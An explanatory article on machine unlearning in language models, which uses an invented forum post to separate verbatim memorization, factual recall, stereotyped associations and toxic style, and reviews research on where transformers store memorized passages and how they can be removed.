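# Memorized Facts, Learned Associations and Toxic Style: Are They Different Targets for Removal from Language Models?

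## How a language model stores what it learned, and what removing it can mean

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Training gives the model grammar and general knowledge. It also leaves content that people later want to remove: passages the model repeats word for word, private or dangerous facts, stereotypes about social groups, and a tendency to produce abuse. Methods that change a trained model so that it no longer shows some specified content are called *machine unlearning*. The choice of method depends on whether the model stores all of this content in the same way, which is not clear. Researchers have sometimes treated all of it as one problem with one kind of solution.

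### Four targets in one invented post

A single document can contain all of these. Suppose somebody posted the following on a web forum, other sites copied it several hundred times, and every copy ended up in a model's training data. The post, the nurse and the hospital are all invented.

> Dana Velling works nights as a nurse at Harrow Lake Hospital. A nurse should know when to keep her mouth shut, and this lying, useless idiot never does.

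Someone who wants this removed from the model could mean the passage, the fact about Velling's employer, the assumption that nurses are women, or the abusive wording, and each has its own test for removal.

The passage is an example of *verbatim memorization*, meaning that the model, given the beginning of the post, continues it word for word. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning methods, measures this. According to *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the tester gives the model the first tokens of a passage and compares its continuation with the true remainder using ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text reappears in the same order in another. For the Velling post, what the score shows depends on where the prompt ends. If it ends just before "Harrow Lake Hospital", the model could continue correctly from knowing the fact just as easily as from having memorized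 the passage. If it ends after the first sentence, the model can produce the second only by having memorized the wording.

The fact is an example of *factual recall*, in which the model gives the right answer about a subject from its weights, however the question is worded. "Where does Dana Velling work?" and "Which hospital employs the nurse Dana Velling?" should both bring out Harrow Lake. *MUSE* used GPT-4 to write its fact questions from excerpts of the passages, and required that common knowledge alone could not supply the answers. Without that condition, a guess such as "in a hospital" might pass for memory. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a related criterion, counting a fact as memorized if the model reproduces it consistently across repeated random samples. A consistent wrong answer also counts, because users will still see it. If Velling left Harrow Lake years ago, the fact is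 out of date but is still the target for removal.

A *stereotyped association* makes a trait more likely for a person because of the social group that the text names. Here, it links nurses with women. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied almost exactly this case in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, mainly using the small early model GPT-2. In their example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14, where 1 counts as unbiased. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The odds are therefore about 7 to 1 for "she" after "nurse", compared with 13 to 1 for "he" after "man", a word that is male by definition. Treating a ratio of 1 as unbiased is a choice, and a model whose pronouns matched the real share of women among nurses would also count as biased.

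*Toxic style* is a tendency to use insulting or abusive wording across many topics. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured it by having models continue 1,199 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection that were meant to provoke extremely toxic continuations. A toxicity classifier then scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.496.

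The pronoun and toxicity tests can be run without mentioning Velling. They measure a *disposition*, a tendency that shows across many inputs, whereas the passage and the fact are single stored items. A disposition and a stored item can produce the same output. If a model calls Velling a useless idiot, that one output is not enough to tell whether the model is reciting the post or is prone to abuse and took her name from the prompt.

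### The parts of the model

The models at issue are transformers. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block (usually called the MLP), and each block takes in the current vector and adds its output to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of this machinery, and with normalization left out, layer *l* computes

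$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Each block changes the vector only by adding to it, so the final vector is a sum that researchers can split into each component's contribution.

Attention moves information between tokens. An *attention head* computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies a transformed part of the relevant tokens' vectors to the current token. In "Dana Velling works nights as a nurse at", the vector for "at" contains no information about Velling until attention heads copy some from her name.

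The MLP handles each token's vector separately. It consists of many *neurons*, each with a key $k_i$ and a *value vector* $v_i$, and its output is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the current vector matches the neuron's key, and the function $\sigma$ turns the match into an activation $m_i$. The neuron's value vector is multiplied by this activation and added to the residual stream, so a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing. This interpretation goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that a key picks out a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Later work uses much the same formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable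 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it with additional constant terms, and Yang and colleagues note that the gated units in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models still produce a weighted sum of value vectors but compute the weights differently.

Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions in the same space, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. It is therefore too simple to picture the Velling fact as a single neuron whose key matches the end of her name and whose value vector raises the probability of "Harrow". Deleting a neuron because it is active on Velling's name would probably damage something else.

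A *direction* in this sense is a vector along which some property varies, and the usual way to find one is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Yang and colleagues ran a dataset of 561,808 labeled comments through each of their four models, averaged the final-layer residual stream over the tokens of each comment, and fitted

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(W \cdot \bar{x} + b).$$

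The probes correctly classified more than 91% of held-out comments, and the vector $W$ then served as the toxicity direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, a caution Zhang and colleagues apply to probing in general.

To learn what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. They can switch a component off (*ablation*) and see whether the behavior suffers, or copy activations from one run into another (*activation patching*). For example, the prompt in one run might be "Dana Velling works nights as a nurse at", while the prompt in a second run has a different name and "Harrow" is an unlikely next token. If copying the output of one attention head from the first run into the second makes "Harrow" likely, that head carried information about Velling's employer. Roughly, ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the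 behavior, and patching tests whether it is enough to bring the behavior back. Finding the responsible components in this way is called *localization*.

*Steering* intervenes on a direction rather than a component. Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the toxicity direction from the final-layer residual stream at every token, $x' = x - \alpha W$, without changing the weights. The toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.496 to 0.335, so the direction the probe found does affect the output. But the model also lost some general competence, as its log perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 1.94 to 2.72.

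### What the weights hold and what the output shows

A model can fail to produce something that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from expression with two definitions. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the training text, such as the original article cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact if it answers four questions correctly, two in each direction (from subject to object and back) with different wordings. A question counts as answered correctly when more than half of the gradable responses are correct. The second definition is much stricter, so a model can encode a fact that is too hard to get out for it to count as known.

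The gap between what models encode and what they can recall was large even in what were then frontier models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. A looser standard would lower the second range, because failing one question in four was enough for a fact to count as not known. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know.

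Sometimes a model needs only the first token of an answer to get the rest right. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, only the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token made every model worse. The cue gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. However, the models could also answer most of the questions corrected this way by reasoning without the cue.

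After unlearning, a model that answers "I don't know" when someone asks where Dana Velling works may still finish "Harrow" correctly, or complete the forum post from its first three words. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls knowledge that a model holds but does not show "hidden knowledge", and notes that it can surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

### Suppression, erasure and the retrained model

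Erasure removes content from a model's weights, while suppression only keeps it out of the outputs. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, and they trace much confusion in law and policy to treating the two as interchangeable. They stress that a model is not a database. Nobody can look up the Velling post in the parameters and delete that entry.

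According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, suppression can act on the input, the activations inside the model or the scores for the next token, while methods that aim at removal concentrate on the weights. But changing the weights does not prove that the information was erased. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains that training a model to stop reporting an attribute of its input makes the corresponding output small, but a small further change may be enough to make the model recognize the attribute again. Recognition has to mean distinguishing inputs with the attribute from inputs without it, since the output can be made larger whether or not the model can do this. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) ran a restoration test on 12 unlearning methods and found that most left the supposedly removed information in the intermediate layers. They tested image classifiers,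 so the result only suggests that the same could happen in language models. The equivalent check for language models is often a relearning test, which measures whether a little further training brings the content back faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the *forget set*, the examples whose influence should be removed. Under the classical definition of full erasure, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state in *Position*, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or within some tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this kind of erasure.

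That definition gives a clear answer for two of the targets in the Velling post and an odd one for the others. A model retrained without the several hundred copies would not contain the passage, nor the fact, provided no other document mentions where Velling works. The assumption that nurses are women and the readiness to insult people would hardly change, because countless other documents teach them. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that removal in this sense works on discrete pieces of training data and cannot remove patterns learned across many of them. Reducing stereotyping requires a model that differs from the retrained one, and a list of documents to leave out cannot define how different it should be.

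Yoon and colleagues conclude that aims of this sort should go by other names, such as alignment, suppression or editing. But most work on language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, partly because retraining a large model for comparison is rarely feasible. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the working goal as a model that no longer memorizes the content of the forget set and preserves everything else. All four targets count as candidates for unlearning only in this looser sense. However, the looser sense makes it possible to mistake a model that merely refuses to answer for one that has unlearned. As Yoon and colleagues observe, a retrained model might still guess some words of the right answer and earn a ROUGE score above zero. A model that refuses every question scores near zero, so it resembles the retrained model less.

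### What unlearning methods optimize

Most methods that change the weights fit one template. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives it in its plainest form:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $D_r$ is the *retain set*, examples on which behavior should stay the same. The forget loss falls as the model stops showing the target, and the retain loss rises when anything else changes. $\lambda$ sets how much one loss counts relative to the other.

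Methods differ mostly in the forget loss, which can penalize the probability of the unwanted text or reward a refusal. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations. Its forget loss is the squared distance between the activations on the forget set and a fixed random vector, and its retain loss is the squared distance between the activations on the retain set and those of the original model. The forget and retain losses can be hard to balance. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used an algorithm to adjust the weight on the retain loss during training. On the same toxicity task, the final weight was 78 for one model of 7 billion parameters and 0.41 for another.

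The template's formula contains no term for erasure. Training makes whatever change to the weights lowers the total, so it may block the route from the name to the answer if that lowers the total more easily than removing the fact. Somebody also has to write the forget set. For the passage, it is simply the Velling post. For the fact, it should include questions and paraphrases, and the retain set should cover Velling's colleagues and other hospitals so that the model does not lose facts about them as well. The post is nearly useless as a forget set for the association and the style, because the model's behavior has to change on thousands of sentences about other people. The retain set must also somehow preserve the model's ability to say truthfully that a particular nurse is a woman, or to recognize an insult when a moderator asks about one.

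### Five tests of whether two targets differ

Published taxonomies tend to sort unlearning by method or by the form of the request. Five kinds of evidence can help show whether two removal targets differ inside the model.

One way to compare targets is to find the components that each depends on. If ablating a set of attention heads and neurons stops the model from reciting the post but doesn't change which pronouns it uses after "nurse", the two behaviors depend on different components. Overlap is a matter of degree, and some is guaranteed because some neurons respond to several concepts.

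*Specific or shared storage.* The weights that link Velling to Harrow Lake might store only that fact, or they might help store every fact about where people work. An association between nurses and women is shared almost by definition, because it has to affect sentences about nurses whom the training data never mentioned. In *Hubble*, the closest real experiment to the invented post, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted book passages, synthetic biographies and other texts, each up to 256 times. They chose the number of copies of each text at random, so differences in memorization can be attributed to that number. The models memorized some attributes in the biographies, such as occupation and email address, differently from others. They could also memorize one fact from a document but not another, so the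 unit of storage is not simply the document.

*Triggers.* Each target needs a different input to bring it out. The passage needs its own opening words, the fact needs Velling's name, the association needs only the word "nurse", and the abuse may need only a hostile prompt. These differences are easy to observe, but they can be overrated because one stored item can have both weak and strong triggers. When Wei and colleagues prompted their 8-billion-parameter model with most of a biography, it supplied the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy after just 16 copies in training. Accuracy was significantly lower when the prompt contained only the person's name, even though the target was the same fact.

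*Origin in the training data.* Targets may differ in the kind of training text the model learned them from. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better on the name-only prompts than the one trained on exact copies, so varied wording made the facts easier to reach from a new question. This test is hard to run for an association or a style, because the model learns those from a far more diffuse set of documents. Researchers can insert a few hundred biographies into the training data, but a similar test of an association might require controlling every mention of nurses on the web, which isn't feasible.

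*Separate removal.* This test applies an unlearning method to each target in turn and measures all four before and after. Two targets are fully separable if each can be removed while the other stays. Often only one of them can be. A model can lose the wording of the post and still know the name of Velling's employer, but if it has truly lost the name, it can no longer recite the post in full.

Evidence on whether one target can be removed without the other bears most directly on the choice of method, because the other kinds of evidence don't settle whether separate removal will work. Two targets may sit in different layers and still depend on a shared earlier step, such as the one that recognizes Velling's name, so a method that damages this step removes both. Two behaviors may also run through the same neurons, and training may still find a small change across many weights that affects only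 one of them. Evidence about components, triggers or origins gives reason to expect that separate removal will succeed or fail, but that expectation still has to be tested by experiment.

A weakness of the experiment is that its result depends on the removal method as well as on the two targets. If removing the passage also removes the fact, the method may have been too crude to separate them. If only the passage disappears, the method may just have stopped the opening words from triggering it. That would show that the two can be separated in the model's output, but not that they are stored separately. The experiment therefore also has to check whether the passage was erased.

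Few results meet this standard in both directions. In four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Atil and colleagues found that an objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one they built around toxicity directions reduced it by 6–24%. This is good evidence that the two aims call for different forget losses in models of this size. It doesn't show whether a model can lose the knowledge and keep the toxicity unchanged, or the reverse, because a method that barely works on a target provides little evidence about what that target shares with related ones.

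## Passages repeated word for word

### The 32-token test

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization with a passage of 64 tokens from the training data. They give the model the first 32 tokens and let it continue by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable next token at every step. If the next 32 tokens match the training text exactly, the passage is *32-extractable*. The Velling post has only about 35 tokens, too few for this test, so suppose that every copy also carried the forum's standard legal notice underneath. The prompt would then contain nearly the whole post. The model would have to supply the post's last few tokens and the beginning of the notice, and even one wrong comma would make it fail.

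The length is a convention. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation are also common. At either length, a small error rate per token makes a complete match much less likely. A model that picks each token correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes all 32 tokens only 52% of the time. At 95% per token, it completes them 19% of the time.

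A test that requires word-for-word repetition is fragile, because a passage that fails it may still be in the model almost complete. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) drew passages from a public list of text memorized by Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages exactly, and think that small numerical differences in hardware and software changed a few tokens. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can also concentrate its probability on several near copies of a passage that differ only in punctuation.

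### Three ways to produce an exact copy

A model can also pass the test without having stored the passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the text that Pythia models reproduce into three classes. *Recitation* covers text that occurs often in the training data, with a threshold of six duplicates. Software licenses, liturgy and website boilerplate belong here, and so would the Velling post, which has several hundred copies. *Reconstruction* covers text with a pattern that allows only one sensible continuation. The paper's rules detect short units that repeat and numbers that rise in equal steps, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". *Recollection* covers the remaining text, which the model reproduces exactly although it is rare and follows no such pattern.

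Each kind of repetition probably has a different mechanism. A model needs only a general ability to count to continue a number series, so there may be no stored passage to remove, and a method that stopped the model from continuing the series would probably damage that ability. Recollected text is harder to explain than recited text because it has had very few training steps in which to change the weights, while recited text has had many. Prashanth and colleagues also consider recollected text the most relevant to privacy, since personal details may appear in only a few documents.

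The statistics give some support to the division into recited, reconstructed and recollected text. For rare text, each additional copy made memorization more likely up to about five copies, after which further repetition hardly mattered. An unusual prompt did not raise the chance of memorization for reconstructed text, but it did for recited and recollected text, probably because such a prompt occurs before only one continuation. Recollection also grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorized passages in a model of 70 million parameters to 11.3% in one of 12 billion, though recitation remained the majority at every size.

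Recollection is a leftover category, though, and some of it may come from imperfect counting. Many of the examples are legal or liturgical texts, which probably appear across the web in slightly different versions. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inspected the rare sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had apparently memorized. They classed 54% as templates whose variable part was usually in the prompt, and 21% as variants of other texts in spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were number series, repetitions or combinations of common patterns. In each case, either the copies had been undercounted or a checkpoint from before the model trained on the sequence could already produce it.

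The cleanest way to tell a stored passage from a good guess is to compare the model with a reference model that never saw the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) did this for computer code, where strict syntax makes lucky matches likely. It counted a function as memorized only if the model that had seen it reproduced it nearly word for word and the reference model did not. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions met that condition.

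### Two accounts from 2024

In 2024, two groups looked for where a model stores memorized passages and reached rather different answers. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, using 442 passages that it continued correctly for 50 tokens. For each passage they computed the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the model's error on the text rises or falls as each weight changes. Memorized passages had more of their gradient in the lower layers, nearest the input, than other text did.

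One attention head in layer 1 attended mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency in the training data and the attention it received. Stoehr and colleagues suggested that the model may use a passage's rare words to look up the rest. Their perturbation experiments fit that idea for at least some passages. In one example, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, with a random token shortened the exact continuation by 45 tokens.

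They then fine-tuned the model to forget the passages without changing how it handled other text. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, but changing a random 0.1% did not work. Eichin and colleagues describe this result as fine-tuning a single attention head, but the selected weights could lie anywhere in the model except in the embeddings and bias terms.

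Huang and colleagues doubted that a memorized passage is stored in any particular place in a model. They built pairs of models that started from the same Pythia checkpoint and trained on the same data, except that one model in each pair also saw new passages. Even at its peak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once, although the training batches were smaller than Pythia's own, which favors memorization. Memorization from one exposure remains possible in principle. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on random strings of ones and zeros. After training on many other strings, their largest one-layer model learned some new 100-bit strings to 90% accuracy from one presentation. Nobody has shown the same for natural text in a large model.

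More importantly, Huang and colleagues found that not every token in a memorized passage has to come from memory. In the model trained on the passages, they replaced the activations of the prompt tokens, one at a time, with activations from unrelated text. Some memorized tokens changed, while those that didn't tended to depend on nearby grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. In their smallest models, of 160 million parameters, the twin that was not trained on the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. Copying activations from the trained model into its twin could make the twin produce one or two more memorized tokens, but almost never four.

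On this account, the model stores enough to get certain tokens right and predicts the rest using its general language ability. That would explain why later checkpoints and larger models memorized longer stretches after the same number of copies or fewer, and why natural passages were usually easier to memorize than the same tokens in random order. It would also mean that removing everything that produces the passage would harm the model, because that includes its general language ability.

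### How repetition keeps a passage in the weights

Both accounts looked mainly at models that had already memorized their passages. Eichin and colleagues asked what happens to a passage over the course of training. Their starting point is the *loss*, a number that falls as the model assigns a passage higher probability. At each training step the optimizer changes the weights a little in response to a batch of documents, and the loss on any given passage $x$ changes too. They split that change exactly into contributions:

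$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_{z\in\text{batch}}\mathcal I^{z}(x)+\mathcal I^{\text{momentum}}(x)+\mathcal I^{\text{decay}}(x).$$

There is one term for each document $z$ in the batch, one for momentum carried over from earlier steps, and one for weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Each term is a product of three factors:

$$\mathcal I^{z}(x)=-\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u^{z}\rVert\;\cos\!\big(\Phi(x),u^{z}\big).$$

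$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path the weights take during the step. Its length is the *sensitivity*, or how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts when the weights move. The vector $u^{z}$ is the change that the optimizer subtracts from the weights because of document $z$, and its length is the *update size*. The cosine is the *alignment* between the two directions. Training on $z$ makes $x$ more probable if the alignment is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the alignment is near zero, the weights move with little effect on $x$.

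Suppose a batch contains the Velling post and an article about gardening. The post's influence on itself depends on its *self-alignment*, which is below 1 because the optimizer rescales every weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients, turning the update away from the direction of the post's own gradient. The gardening article's alignment with the post would typically be near zero, but a slightly negative alignment, repeated over thousands of articles, would gradually erase the post.

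Eichin and colleagues measured these factors in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, focusing on the 1-billion model. They sampled 32 sequences for each of four classes and filtered out code and repetitive text, so reconstruction played little part. The two control classes contained rare and frequent text that the finished model could not reproduce. In Pythia-1B, the classes differed as follows.

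| Class | Copies in training | 32-extractable | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes | 0.3–0.4 | negative from step 256 on |
| Recollected | up to 5 | yes | about 0.25 | around zero |
| Controls | both kinds | no | about 0.18 | around zero |

If update size and sensitivity were equal, one copy of a recited passage would lower its loss about twice as much as one copy of a control passage. But recited passages had the smallest updates and the highest sensitivity, so any movement of the weights could change their loss substantially, including movements that raised it.

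Eichin and colleagues use the last column to explain why recited text needs repetition. After the first few hundred steps, updates from other documents weakened the model's memory of recited passages, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also weakened it. Each new copy then restores what other documents have undone since the previous one. Recollected passages met hardly any such interference on average, so the effect of a few copies could last.

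This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has a selection effect. A rare passage that other documents kept overwriting would not have been extractable at the end of training, so it could not have entered the recollected class. The finding may therefore be more about which rare passages survive than about a separate way of storing them. Eichin and colleagues computed simulated updates at the saved checkpoints, inserting each passage into a batch of other text. They did not withhold the copies from some point in training to see whether the passage faded, which would test the repair account directly.

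They checked whether the measurements separate memorized text from other text. At step 10,000, a simple linear classifier that used only the loss on a sequence predicted with 84.4% accuracy whether the finished Pythia-1B would reproduce it. Adding the five measurements from the decomposition raised this to 90.6%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model the gain was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%. These percentages are rough because they are based on 128 sequences.

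Pythia learned much of the memorized text early. Average loss on recited passages separated from loss on the controls by step 256, and on recollected passages by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000 the model chose the correct token at more than 80% of positions in the memorized sequences. Its score on a standard test of basic grammar first plateaued at around the same time, so Pythia was memorizing passages while it learned the language. Other documents and weight decay counteracted memorization less as models grew, and in the largest ones weight decay even slightly favored memorized passages. Repetition may therefore matter less in models much bigger than these.

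### Cutting out a few thousandths of a percent

When the same decomposition is split by layer, self-alignment and sensitivity were both highest in the lower layers, in agreement with Stoehr and colleagues. The damage to recited passages from other training data was concentrated in the lowest four layers. Of the component types, MLP layers contributed most to self-alignment in memorized text, about twice as much as in the controls. Contributions peaked in the lower layers but extended through the whole model.

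To test whether these measurements identified weights the model needs, Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights by their total contribution to lowering the loss on the 64 memorized sequences. They then set the highest-ranked weights to zero in the finished model. The first attempts failed because the ranking favored the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. Removing those weights destroyed the model's general ability at the same rate as its memorization.

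With embeddings excluded, zeroing 0.02% of the eligible weights in Pythia-1B, or roughly 160,000 of some 800 million, brought the number of extractable sequences close to zero. This used scores from only the first 2,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, 0.002%, or roughly 16,000 weights, was enough. The paper calls these "top-K%" sets but reports them as fractions (0.0002 and 0.00002). For the smaller interventions, the loss on control sequences rose by less than 0.1. Results were similar in other models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

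In the smaller models, the cruder method of zeroing a single head in the first layer left 5 recited and 1 recollected sequence extractable out of 64. Control loss rose by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.28, a noticeable loss of quality for removing one head. The method worked in models of up to 1 billion parameters but failed from 1.4 billion upward, so single-head results from small models are a poor guide to what will work in larger ones.

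Eichin and colleagues chose which weights to cut using the same 64 sequences on which they measured success, so the result does not show how the cuts affect other memorized passages. Tests on control text showed that the model could still predict ordinary prose, but the researchers acknowledge that the effects on other predictions and the robustness of the removal remain open. Because Pythia's public checkpoints do not include the optimizer's state, they also had to leave out the momentum term and estimate part of that state, and either choice could bias the scores. They studied only verbatim memorization in one family of models.

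### Starting a passage and continuing it

To recite a passage, a model must start it and then continue it without straying, and these two steps may rely on separate mechanisms. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the *circuit* behind each step, the smallest set of connections between components that reproduces the behavior. They used GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continued word for word for 50 tokens.

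The researchers shortened the prompt for each passage until the model stopped reproducing the memorized text, which showed where the two continuations diverge. In one example, the shortened prompt describes Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer. The memorized text continues with a period, but the model predicts "who". To find the starting circuit, they compared these prompts with similar ones from other texts after which the model does predict the memorized token. To find the continuing circuit, they added either the memorized token or the model's predicted token to the same prompt and compared what followed.

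The circuit for starting a memorized passage needed 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, and the circuit for continuing one needed as few as 14. When Lasy and colleagues disrupted the starting circuit during continuation, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to about 13%, as much as if they had disrupted the whole model. The continuing circuit had only 41% of the full effect on starting a passage. So the connections that start a passage also help to continue it, but the continuing circuit alone is not enough to start one reliably.

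The intervention that blocks recitation also carried over to other kinds of text better than the one that causes it. On general web text, disrupting the starting circuit cut accuracy on memorized tokens from 90.5% to 5.2%, while using the continuing circuit to bring recitation back raised it only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small, easily disrupted trigger gives access to a store that is spread through the model and hard to change. This would reconcile their result with the finding of Stoehr and colleagues that memorized passages are harder to disturb than other text. The small circuits make the evidence for the trigger look stronger than it is. They worked when the replacement activations came from carefully matched prompts, but performed poorly when the replacements were zeros or averages. The search method also only approximates the effect of each connection,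 and the model is tiny by current standards.

### What attention patterns add

If recitation, recollection and reconstruction were distinct mechanisms, the model might attend to different tokens in each. In *Guess or Recall*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) treated the attention weights for each 64-token sequence as a set of images, one per layer, and trained small image classifiers to predict the sequence's class. They used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They scored the classifiers by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

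With the three classes of Prashanth and colleagues plus non-memorized text, the worst-recognized class, recollection, scored 64.7. Dentan and colleagues then tried 53 other ways of dividing the material. The best had only three classes, and its lowest score was 89.0. Fewer classes make the task easier, but the best division still scores higher after a correction for chance, at about 84 against 53. It ignores the number of copies and separates non-memorized text from *guess*, where the prompt largely determines the continuation, and from *recall*, which covers all other memorized text.

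This seems to contradict Eichin and colleagues, who found that recited and recollected text behave differently, but both results can hold. They measured how training builds and erodes a memory, and the finished model may still use the same process to produce passages that needed constant relearning and passages that did not. The classifiers also used only attention, so they would have missed a difference in the MLP layers. For choosing a removal method, the distinction between guessed and recalled text is probably more useful than the one between recited and recollected text, because guessed text offers little to remove.

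The disagreement about layers is harder to resolve. In the 12-billion model, lower layers mattered most for recognizing guessed text, and the last layers for recalled text, where each token attended mostly to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues argue that Stoehr and colleagues found lower layers because 54% of their passages were code, which is highly predictable. But Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetition and still found a peak in the lower layers. The methods measure different things, and, as with probes, a layer that helps an outside classifier may not be where the language model stores the text. Ablations test where text is stored more directly, but their results also conflict. Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by removing weights mostly from the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues instead cite *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens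 of Model Attribution*, in which Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced verbatim memorization and preserved performance by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers.

### Why a small cut can break something spread out

Zeroing 0.002% of the weights can stop memorization even though memorization involves the whole model, partly because of how the test works. The test requires an exact copy, so one wrong token counts as failure, and that token also changes the context for every token after it. If Huang and colleagues are right that the memory supplies only some of the tokens, zeroing weights needs to change only one of those to make the copy fail.

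Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) showed the effect on a larger scale in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* by switching off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They chose heads that the model could do without on a collection of Wikipedia text, and did not consider memorization. The number of 32-extractable sequences fell by 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on held-out text from the same collection improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off a different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, also cut the number sharply, so memorization is not located in one particular set. Switching off random sets of the same size suppressed recitation too, but perplexity rose to 147, and the model could barely write anything, memorized or not.

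The model became less confident. On memorized text, the average gap between the scores of the top two candidate tokens fell by half, from 7.68 to 3.86, while on other text it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. An average gap of 3.86 is still large, but the gap is smaller at some positions in a passage, and recitation fails as soon as a wrong token scores highest at one of them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro stress that this evidence is correlational, and that other ways of sampling or longer prompts may still recover the text.

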